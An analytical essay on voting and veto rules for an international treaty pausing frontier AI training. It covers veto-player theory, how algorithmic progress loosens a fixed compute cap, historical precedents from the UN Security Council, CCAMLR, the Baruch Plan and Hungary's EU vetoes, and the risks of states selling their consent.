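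Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone thinking of acting alone to treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors apply the same logic when they vote to convict because everyone else would. A lone objector should also ask why nobody else has objected, but the answer need not change its vote. If only one of five states has favourable evidence, the run has a 93% chance of being unsafe, and almost nothing could justify going ahead. If only one has unfavourable evidence, the chance is 7%, which is still far too high for a government that considers a false approval fifty times as bad as a false refusal.

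The objector has even less reason to give way if the other four all relied on one report. If B did its own tests and the others read the technical body's summary, there are only two pieces of evidence, and they conflict. A member that evaluates models independently should therefore defer less to the majority than a member that doesn't.

### Signs that governments are voting their interests

The damage from self-interested votes depends on the voting rule and on whether the votes are for or against a run. The table again uses five states with separate, 70% reliable evidence. In the middle column, B votes against every run to hold back its rival, and in the last column, A, C and D vote for every run because they expect to profit. The other states vote honestly.

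| Votes needed | All five honest | B always votes against | A, C and D always vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% of unsafe runs and 84% of safe runs approved | 8% and 65% | 100% and 100% |
| Four of five | 3% and 53% | 0.8% and 24% | 51% and 91% |
| All five | 0.2% and 17% | None approved | 9% and 49% |

Majority rule works well when one state is obstructive, but it provides no check on three profiteers. Unanimity still gives some protection against the profiteers, but it lets one obstructive state block every approval. People who expect governments to be too eager for AI will therefore lean towards vetoes, while those who expect governments to sabotage their rivals will lean towards majority rule.

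No record of AI votes exists to test either expectation, but states could collect evidence as they vote under an agreement. Votes that follow alliances, as Russia's and China's joint opposition on Iran at the IAEA appears to, would be one warning sign that states are voting their interests. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because allies also share intelligence and may honestly reach the same view. Comparing votes on similar cases would provide better evidence. If state C approves a training run in state A but rejects one in state B after nearly identical technical reports, C probably did not base its decision on the reports.

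Honest governments should also respond to new evidence. When the technical body corrects a report, some may still vote yes and others no, but their estimates of the danger should move in the same direction. The agreement could require each government to state, before the tests, which results would change its mind. A government would then need to explain itself if it got those results and did not move, or if it dropped its objection without new evidence, perhaps after a concession on trade.

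It would be harder to check whether a government's judgements were accurate. If states refuse a training run, no one learns whether it would have been safe, and if they approve an unsafe one, they might find out only through an irreversible disaster. But governments' experts could also forecast smaller events, such as whether an outside team will get a model to evade its monitors within a month. Over a few dozen forecasts, experts who tried to assess the danger should score better than those who gave whatever answers supported their government's position.

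Even then, some motives would be hard to tell apart. A government that fears AI and one that wants to slow a richer rival might both oppose every run and give the same reasons. If both had their own laboratories, a proposal to lower the cap for everyone would help to separate them, since only the one that fears AI would have a clear reason to vote for it.

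## Do vetoes freeze decisions, and does a frozen pause hold?

A government with a veto can keep any arrangement it likes, whatever its reasons. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this in *Veto Players* (2002). In his theory, the status quo is the policy now in force, and a change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of such changes the winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo stays, even if no player would have chosen it.

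Adding a veto player may shrink the winset, the set of changes that every veto player would accept, but never enlarges it. The distance between the players' preferences matters more than the number of players. On a single scale, a new player whose preference lies between those of the existing players makes no difference, because any change that satisfies both extremes will also satisfy the new player.

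Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on labour laws passed in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalition governments whose parties stood further apart passed fewer significant laws on working time and conditions.

### Three powers and a line of caps

Suppose three powers must all consent to any change in a cap on training compute. The cautious power would ideally set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, the middle power at 10^25 and the permissive power at 10^26.5 (about 3.2 × 10^26). Between any two caps, each power prefers the one closer to its ideal, measured in powers of ten.

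| Cap in force | Can all three agree to change it? | Caps they all prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Yes | Between 10^23 and 10^25 |
| Anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26.5 | No | None |
| 10^27 | Yes | Between 10^26 and 10^27 |
| 10^28 | Yes | Between 10^25 and 10^28 |

Any cap from 10^24 to 10^26.5 is frozen once adopted, because moving it in either direction takes it further from some state's ideal. A cap outside that range can move. At 10^27, for example, even the permissive power wants a slightly tighter cap, but it will not accept anything below 10^26, which is further from its ideal than 10^27 is.

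If the permissive power left the group, the frozen range would shrink to between 10^24 and 10^25. If a fourth power that wanted 10^28 joined, the range would extend up to 10^28, and the others could no longer lower a cap of 10^27. If instead any two of the original three powers could change the cap, only the middle power's 10^25 would be stable, because whatever the alternative, at least two of them would prefer 10^25.

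When several caps could pass, the power that writes the proposal has an advantage. If the existing cap is 10^28, the cautious power would propose a cap just above 10^25, the lowest that the permissive power would accept. The permissive power would propose its own ideal, and the other two would accept that rather than keep 10^28. The two proposals differ by a factor of about 30.

### Deadlock as the purpose

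A supporter of vetoes can argue that a wide frozen range, which looks like a defect in most areas of policy, is the purpose of a scale-up agreement. Suppose the three powers have adopted a cap of 10^25. The permissive power then cannot raise it, even if it wins over the middle power. A new government in one country or a year of heavy lobbying by a laboratory would not be enough to raise it either. The pause would continue even if the powers never reached another agreement.

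A 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which bans mining in Antarctica and has no end date, is a good precedent. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the agreement of all the states that take part in the treaty's decisions. States have not lifted it or come close to doing so. However, the ban has been easier to keep than a cap on AI training would be, because no company has had a profitable Antarctic mine ready to open.

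The argument for deadlock also depends on a strict cap already being in force. No cap exists now, so the status quo is whatever the laboratories choose to train. If the largest run would otherwise use 10^28 FLOP, the three powers can all accept any cap between 10^25 and 10^28, and the permissive power has no reason to accept the low end unless the others offer it something. Vetoes would preserve a strict pause once one existed, but they make it harder to reach one.

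Even a strict cap will not stay equally strict by itself.

### How far a fixed cap drifts in three years

As methods improve, a cap that nobody can lower permits more capable models each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. He concludes that governments must lower the threshold if a dangerous model becomes trainable below it.

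The table shows what the published rates would do to a cap of 10^24 FLOP if they continued for three years.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 FLOP run could match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, low end | 2 times | A run of 8 × 10^24 today |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| International AI Safety Report, high end | 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 |
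| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10^27 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range from a 2024 study. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in the same field. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later training stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

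Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models score near the maximum on tests too soon for the tests to show long trends. The paper gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Compounded over three years, that range becomes 8 to 125,000.

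Newer data suggest that progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI reduces the loss as much in five months as it used to in three years.

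These figures do not directly measure the drift of a fixed cap, because OpenAI could lower its loss by using more compute as well as better methods. The break in the trend may also exaggerate the change, because part of the steep fall could have been a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used.

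### Whether a pause would slow the drift

A pause might itself slow the drift, because some improvements pay off mainly in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain averages 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain averages about 1.5-fold. In three years, training efficiency for the permitted models would rise 15-fold at the higher rate and 3.5-fold at the lower.

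They attribute this to a few inventions, above all the transformer, that give larger savings as runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A cap stops compute from growing, so it may also remove part of the drift.

I would be a mistake to rely on this too much.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than 10^24 FLOP. Better training data also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times more efficient in six years, or about 7 times in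 three. A treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not on data would leave most of this gain unrestricted.

Existing models would also help smaller ones catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A laboratory under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could distil a model it had trained before the pause with a hundred times as much compute.

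Drift also undermines inspection. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, a single chip could do the work of those 16 in about two and a half years, or in about fourteen months if it falls tenfold a year. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He expects a pause of more than a few months to need some limits on research.

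### When the powers would agree to repair the cap

The three powers care about FLOP only because it affects what a model can do. Suppose they adopt a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and training methods then become ten times more efficient each year. After one year, a model trained at the cap can do what would have required 10^26 FLOP at the start. The cautious and middle powers want to lower the cap, but the permissive power still finds it too strict and vetoes the change.

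The permissive power will agree to a reduction only once the cap allows more capable AI than 10^26.5 FLOP could have produced at the start. That takes eighteen months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, a little over three years if it grows threefold, and ten months if it grows sixtyfold. By then the cap is in effect about 30 times looser than when the powers adopted it, although the number in the treaty has not changed. The powers can then end the deadlock, but only by agreeing on reductions that keep the cap fairly close to the permissive power's ideal.

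One remedy is to write the reductions into the original agreement. If the cap fell tenfold each year unless all three powers agreed to stop it, any one power could use its veto to keep the schedule in place. But the right rate is hard to choose. After three years, a tenfold schedule would leave the cap 125 times too strict if progress were actually twofold a year, and 125 times too loose if it were fiftyfold. Letting the technical body measure progress and set the reduction each year would probably work better. Each reduction would stand unless all three powers voted to overturn it.

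Another remedy is to limit something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms and data lower the loss just as extra compute does, so the limit would account for them without a vote.

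In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned of drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. He adds that scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits up text, so rival laboratories' scores are hard to compare.

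If a treaty limited both compute and loss, it would need a rule for updating each limit, and a veto over updates would cause the same problem for both.

### What the Security Council's vetoes have blocked

The UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, has the longest record of great-power vetoes. The totals below run to the end of 2025 and are rounded because published counts differ slightly.

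| Permanent member | Vetoes | When it cast them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | About 150 | More than 100 before 1970, more than 30 since 2011 |
| United States | More than 80 | All since March 1970 |
| Britain | About 30 | None since December 1989 |
| China | About 20 | Mostly since 2007 |
| France | Fewer than 20 | None since December 1989 |

In the UN's first decade, the Soviet Union mainly used its veto to stop countries from joining. The United States has most often vetoed resolutions critical of Israel, including several calls for a ceasefire in Gaza between 2023 and 2025. Since 2011, Russia has vetoed resolutions on Syria, often with China, and on its own invasion of Ukraine.

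The veto has not completely frozen the UN Security Council, which has adopted about 2,800 resolutions, roughly ten for each draft that was vetoed. But that ratio understates the veto's effect, because governments often drop a draft when they expect a veto. Deadlock is concentrated in disputes to which a permanent member or its close ally is a party. In an AI agreement, the states with vetoes would be parties to nearly every important dispute.

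In April 2022 the UN General Assembly tried to discourage vetoes by adopting resolution 76/262, which requires the Assembly to meet and debate any veto within ten working days. A permanent member that casts a veto now has to hear other governments' criticism, but the Assembly cannot override the veto. Permanent members vetoed at least fifteen drafts in the next three and a half years, compared with about eight in the three and a half years before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so the debates may still have deterred a few vetoes, but there is no sign of a large effect.

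One Russian veto is especially relevant to a pause because it ended the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes but left the sanctions in force. The sanctions have no end date, so they continue until the Security Council votes to lift them, but the panel needed its mandate renewed each year. In March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia voted against, so the panel closed at the end of April.

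Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. They could do this because much of the evidence came from ships, banks and intelligence services outside North Korea. Inspectors of AI data centres would depend much more on access to the sites, which outside governments could not grant themselves. An AI agreement should therefore give its inspectors a mandate that lasts as long as the cap.

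### Reserves and krill limits around Antarctica

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, has 27 members and decides matters of substance by consensus. In 2016 it agreed to create a reserve of about 1.5 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, and it has not created another since.

CCAMLR's latest meeting ended in Hobart on 30 October 2026 with no new marine reserve for the tenth year running, and with no revised rules for krill fishing (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The failed proposals included a reserve off the western Antarctic Peninsula (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Proposals for East Antarctica and the Weddell Sea have also failed year after year.

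Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, describes how China and Russia blocked new reserves for a decade. China now appears to have its own proposal, so it may come to want the other states' consent. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reported that the Hobart talks fell short of agreement but built momentum for breaking the deadlock in 2027.

The consensus rule that has blocked other proposed reserves has protected the Ross Sea reserve just as firmly. The reserve lasts for 35 years, and a government that regrets agreeing to it cannot reopen it alone. This supports the argument for deadlock, since a restriction with a distant end date has survived ten years of disputes.

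CCAMLR allows boats to catch 620,000 tonnes of krill a year in the main fishing area. It used to divide that total among four zones so that the fleet would not overfish the places where penguins and whales feed. The division expired in 2024 because members could not agree to renew it, but the overall limit had no end date and stayed in force. In 2025 the fleet reached that limit for the first time, and the season closed early.

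Members sometimes disagree about the default that applies when a vote fails. In 2021 Russia blocked the catch limit for toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish, around South Georgia. The United States held that nobody could legally fish there without an agreed limit. Britain, which governs the islands, licensed boats anyway. If an AI agreement left the default equally unclear, a power could treat a failed vote on the cap as permission to train.

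### Delay when everyone could gain

Veto player theory explains why some changes are impossible. Even when a change would benefit everyone, agreement can come slowly because the parties haggle over the terms. The economists Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg studied this delay in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013) and *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining* (2015).

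In these experiments, one member of a small group proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the group votes on a new proposal. Miller and Vanberg found that first proposals failed more often under unanimity than under majority rule, and more often in groups of seven than in groups of three. Many people rejected any offer below an equal share, and under unanimity one such person was enough to cause a delay.

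To see how fast this effect can grow, suppose the proposer makes every other state an offer, and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting.

| Group and rule | Chance that a proposal passes | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, majority | 96% | 1.04 |
| Three members, unanimity | 64% | 1.6 |
| Seven members, majority | 98% | 1.02 |
| Seven members, unanimity | 26% | 3.8 |

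Students dividing a small sum have much less at stake than governments, which can also trade concessions across many subjects. Delay hurts everyone in the experiments, but it would not under an AI agreement. The pause continues while states argue over raising the cap, so the cautious powers lose little. If states are arguing over lowering it, the cap gets looser as methods improve. If methods improve tenfold a year, six months of delay makes the cap about three times as loose.

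### The Baruch Plan and a veto over punishment

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative to a new UN commission, proposed international control of atomic energy, with penalties that no country could veto. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

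Baruch insisted that violators face swift punishment and that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". With a veto, a permanent member of the Security Council could build a bomb and then block any penalty against itself.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a different plan. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He refused any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union expected the United States to command a majority in both the Security Council and the new authority, so majority decisions on punishment could have given a legal basis for a war against the Soviet Union. It also objected to letting the authority decide where Soviet power stations and factories could use atomic energy. Later in 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that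 inspectors could do their daily work without a veto, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan would have limited the Soviet Union's veto, but it then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In June 1948, after a long stalemate, the Soviet Union blocked a resolution endorsing the commission's work. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

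The dispute over the veto was probably not the only reason the plan failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries submitted to inspection. Even so, Baruch's clause gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse and would have gained the United States little. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan without the clause, thought it pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rule.

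### A veto over permission and a veto over enforcement

Baruch was right that a power should not be able to veto punishment for its own violation. But the treaty also needed the agreement of any power that could defy the penalty. The same would be true of the United States and China in an AI agreement. A single veto covering every decision would have very different effects on a pause.

| Decision that one power blocks | What happens | Effect on the pause |
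|---|---|---|
| Raising the cap | The cap stays | It continues |
| Lowering the cap | The cap stays while methods improve | It weakens each year |
| Renewing the inspectors' mandate | The inspectors leave | It continues on paper, unwatched |
| Penalising a violation | The violator keeps training | It ends for that power |

The argument that vetoes are meant to cause paralysis applies only to the decisions in the top row. The MIRI draft gives each power a veto over those decisions, but also over most decisions to tighten or enforce the limits. Its limits would hold firmly against an open proposal to relax them, but much less well against better algorithms or a power that cheats.

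A great power might give up its veto over some enforcement decisions, and Molotov's concession suggests that it would give up a veto over inspection more readily than one over punishment. An AI agreement could let the technical body inspect sites, declare a breach and publish its evidence without anyone's consent, and leave each government to choose its own response. The accused power could still ignore the finding, but the other governments would know that the pause had ended. They might not learn this if the accused could veto the inspection.

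## What do states extract for lifting a veto?

Governments use vetoes to win concessions as well as to block decisions. If a decision's supporters would gain more from it than the one state blocking it would lose, some concession would leave both sides better off, and the deadlock should end once they find it. A permissive power might get a higher compute cap by offering a cautious power a trade concession.

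Concessions do not always get a veto lifted. No offer has yet persuaded the United States to let the WTO refill its Appellate Body. When a state is willing to lift its veto in exchange for something, the terms depend mainly on how much the other states lose by waiting and on what they could do without the objector.

### What sets the price

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback fixed in advance applies. The worse the fallback is for voters, the further the official can move the budget from what they want. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews later work on bargaining between presidents and legislatures.

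The same reasoning applies if State A proposes a scale-up and State B can only say yes or no. A has to offer a lot if the cap stays in place after a refusal, because B is then comfortable refusing, but A can offer very little if the cap lapses.

Suppose a scale-up is worth 100 to a coalition of A, C and D, while B, which can block it, expects to lose 20 from the added risk. If the coalition has no alternative, B can demand up to 100 and will accept no less than 20. If they split the difference, B gets 60. Suppose instead that the coalition could use its chips for a smaller project, worth 70, under the existing cap. B's consent then adds only 30, so B can get at most 30, and splitting the difference gives it 25.

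If B expected to lose 40 instead of 20, the two sides could not agree on a price, and the coalition would take the smaller project. A safe alternative therefore limits what B can extort while still letting it refuse a run it really fears.

Vetoing is less safe for a state when others can act anyway. Erik Voeten argued in 2001 that a superpower's ability to act outside the UN Security Council changes what the other permanent members will accept. They may let through a resolution they dislike because a veto would lead to action they could not influence. NATO had shown that this was possible in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation. The last row of the table applies this to a coalition that would train outside the agreement.

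| If B refuses, the coalition will | Most the coalition would pay | Least B would accept | Midway price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Run a smaller project under the cap, worth 70 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Leave and train anyway, gaining 70 and costing B 30 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

In the last case, B loses 30 from an uninspected run but only 20 from an inspected one, so it would give up as much as 10 to keep the run inside the agreement. Because of its threat, the coalition can get B's consent while offering little in return, even if B's doubts about safety are well founded.

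A more patient state can also extract more. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If a month's delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for both sides, they divide the gain roughly equally. If it reduces the value by 10% for the coalition and only 5% for B, B gets about two thirds. During a pause, a cautious government would usually be more patient than one whose laboratory has idle chips.

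A deal can also fail even when every state would lift its veto for some price. If three states can each block a training run worth 100 and each insists on 40, their demands total 120 and the run fails, even if all three would have settled for 30. A state may also refuse a good offer so that it seems harder to satisfy next time.

States without a veto should get very little from this kind of bargaining. Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, found that they earn nothing in equilibrium. A proposal needs every veto holder, but one ordinary member can replace another, so ordinary members undercut each other. Winter also examined two possible remedies, setting a deadline for negotiations and adding members without vetoes. In practice, weaker states do somewhat better than the model implies. Allen and Yuen (2022), in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*, show that the Council's rules let its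 less powerful members influence what resolutions contain.

### What a Security Council vote has been worth

The best data on payments cover the UN Security Council's ten elected members, who serve for two years and have no veto. One power index gives each of them less than 0.2% of the voting power, compared with 19.6% for each permanent member, so their votes might seem hardly worth buying.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares developing countries' aid during their terms on the Council with their aid at other times. In data covering 5,425 country-years between 1946 and 2001, US aid rose by 59% on average during a country's term, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. It did not rise in years when the Council got little news coverage. In the third of years with the most coverage, it rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million.

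The 59% figure is imprecise, as its margin of error runs from about zero to 155%. The timing is more persuasive, because aid rose in the year a country won its election and fell soon after its term ended, although its needs had presumably not changed so abruptly. *Foreign aid funnel?* (Reynolds and Winters, 2016) tested related findings by simulating plausible membership histories and checking how often chance produced an equally strong pattern. The results largely supported the earlier work.

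Lenders in which the United States has great influence also seem to favour Council members. In *Global horse trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. They also found some evidence that members' programmes had fewer conditions. In a companion study, they found that members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

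None of this proves that countries sold their votes. Most Council votes are unanimous, as Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, points out, so donors might be rewarding a country's new prominence. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, therefore collected 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. Members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42% more American aid, and about 51% more in loans from the IMF and from the World Bank. Members that broke with it even once received no significant increase. (For World Bank loans, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.)

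The United States tended to reward friendly governments with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. Former American officials deny buying votes. Peter Burleigh, acting ambassador to the UN in 1998 and 1999, said he knew of no active effort to adjust aid to upcoming votes, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. Researchers also disagree about how the money affects the countries that get it. Bashir and Lim (2013) found no support for a well-known claim that aid in exchange for votes explains why Council members later do badly.

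Abolishing vetoes would not end this trade. Dippel studied the International Whaling Commission, where every country has one vote and none has a veto. When a country joined the pro-whaling side, Japan, which supports whaling, raised its annual aid to that country by about $18 per inhabitant within two years and kept it there. Aid from the United States, Britain and France fell by a similar amount, but it had started falling before the country joined.

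There is much less evidence on what veto holders receive. China abstained in November 1990 when the Security Council authorised force against Iraq. Dreher and colleagues cite an accusation by a congressman, Henry Gonzalez, that the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. There is a longer record of such concessions in the European Union.

### What Hungary got for its vetoes

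Under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, Hungary repeatedly held up EU decisions on Ukraine while the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts.

| Date | What Hungary held up | What it obtained | What the others could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | A ban on Russian oil | An exemption for oil delivered by pipeline | Very little |
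| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax | A freeze on €6.3 billion of its funds instead of €7.5 billion, and approval of its €5.8 billion recovery plan | Guarantee the loan themselves |
| December 2023 | The start of Ukraine's membership talks | Access to €10.2 billion, the day before the summit | Very little |
| February 2024 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | A yearly debate on the aid, with no veto | Send aid themselves |
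| December 2025 | A €90 billion loan to Ukraine | Exemption from the loan's costs | Lend without it |

The European Commission said it released the €10.2 billion because Hungary had reformed its courts, and denied that the money was a payment. The European Parliament was unconvinced and sued the Commission. Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the membership talks, then blocked the €50 billion that night.

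By February 2024 the other EU states had prepared to pay Ukraine without Hungary, and the *Financial Times* had reported on an EU document about how cutting funding could damage Hungary's economy. Orbán lifted his veto in return for a debate. Five episodes are too few to be conclusive, but they fit the bargaining model fairly well, since Hungary obtained more when the other states lacked an alternative.

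The other governments also learned to remove opportunities for a veto. EU sanctions normally need unanimous renewal every six months, which had given Hungary a regular chance to threaten the freeze on Russia's central bank assets. In December 2025 the EU extended that freeze indefinitely under an emergency power that requires only a qualified majority.

But one step in the €90 billion loan still required unanimity. Hungary blocked it in February 2026, after Russian oil stopped flowing through a damaged pipeline in Ukraine. The loan went through in April, once the oil was flowing again and Orbán had lost a parliamentary election. New sanctions and each stage of Ukraine's accession also require unanimity, so another government could try the same tactics.

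Hungary did not trade away all of its vetoes. For more than two years it blocked €6.6 billion meant to reimburse countries that had sent weapons to Ukraine, and no offer persuaded it to stop. Hungary either would not trade this veto at all or wanted more than anyone would offer, so states can't always get a veto lifted by offering concessions.

### What a government could ask for in exchange for a training run

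A state that is behind in AI could ask for chips, access to the new model or a share of its profits. Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington and Beijing to bargain over. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let American companies sell high-end chips to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). But Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China.

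A veto over American training runs would give China a formal opportunity to ask for more chips. It is less certain how much China would agree to in return, because it is also determined to build its own supply chain. Chips are a poor concession from a safety point of view, because they would let China train larger models in exchange for letting the United States do the same.

Giving a lagging state access to the finished model would narrow its disadvantage but also spread a possibly dangerous system. Money seems safer, although a government could spend it on chips. In either case, the lagging state would want compensation before the run, since the leading state would have less reason to keep its promises once it had the model.

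The two powers could also trade approvals without any payment. Under MIRI's two-power draft, for example, each government could promise that its inspectors would sign off on the other's runs if the other's inspectors did the same. An unsafe run would then go ahead whenever either government misjudged it, as if neither had a veto.

A leading state could also pay smaller countries to accept a risk, and vetoes offer some protection against this. Suppose A wants approval for a run worth 50 to it, and each of the other four states would sell its vote for 15. With a simple majority, A needs two more votes, which cost 30. With unanimity, it needs all four, which cost at least 60, more than the run is worth. Majority voting prevents one state from holding out for a high price, but it lets a rich buyer choose the cheapest sellers. The sums paid to Security Council members were tiny compared with the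 cost of a frontier training run, so a wealthy government could probably afford to buy many votes.

### China and a permanent second place

At present, training continues unless the United States and China agree to slow it, so the government that wants a slowdown has to offer the other something in return for its consent. If a pause were already in place, the government that wants to train would have to make the offer.

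Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal.

The claim about second place is plausible, and it means equal limits might seem unequal to China. If both countries stopped at the same compute cap, American laboratories would keep whatever lead they had in models, chips and unpublished methods. China could reasonably ask for access to some of these, or for a cap that lets it catch up before both countries stop.

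Trade pressure makes refusal more expensive, so China should accept less in return for its consent, much as Hungary did when it faced a loss of EU funds. But the threat also costs the country making it, and China can make threats of its own. In 2025 it answered American pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need, and the two governments settled on a truce. Hungary, a small and dependent economy, had no comparable leverage over the other 26 EU members. Threatening a large economy like China's may just start a trade war.

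Besides payment, China would want confidence that the United States is constrained too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has this confidence about the other. Inspections and other means of detecting cheating could provide it, and trade would not replace them.

The United States and China have not yet tried a serious exchange of this kind. Their September 2026 summit produced the AI safety channel and a promise to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). There is no sign that either side traded one for the other. Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that both governments had chosen ceremony over action.

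### When compensation corrupts the judgement

If a state drops its objection to a training run after receiving a shipment of chips, the other members learn nothing about whether the run is safe. Governments that expect something in return for dropping objections also have a reason to raise them, so the other members can no longer trust the original objection, which the state might have invented to get more chips.

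The harm also extends beyond the parties to the sale. Suppose a run is worth 100 to A, with an expected loss of 20 for B and 150 for the rest of the world. If A pays B 60 to lift its veto, both come out ahead by 40, but the world as a whole loses 70 in expectation. A price negotiated by two governments can leave out everyone else's losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophic AI accident would fall on people outside both countries.

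Defenders of compensation reply that without it there may be no agreement at all. The Montreal Protocol supports their view. India and China, which expected to need far more refrigerators, were reluctant to give up cheap ozone-destroying chemicals after richer countries had already benefited from them. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

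I find the reply convincing for restrictions and much weaker for permissions.

The fund paid countries for the cost of complying with a limit, which reduced pollution for everyone. By contrast, paying a state to stop objecting to a training run removes a safeguard that other countries rely on.

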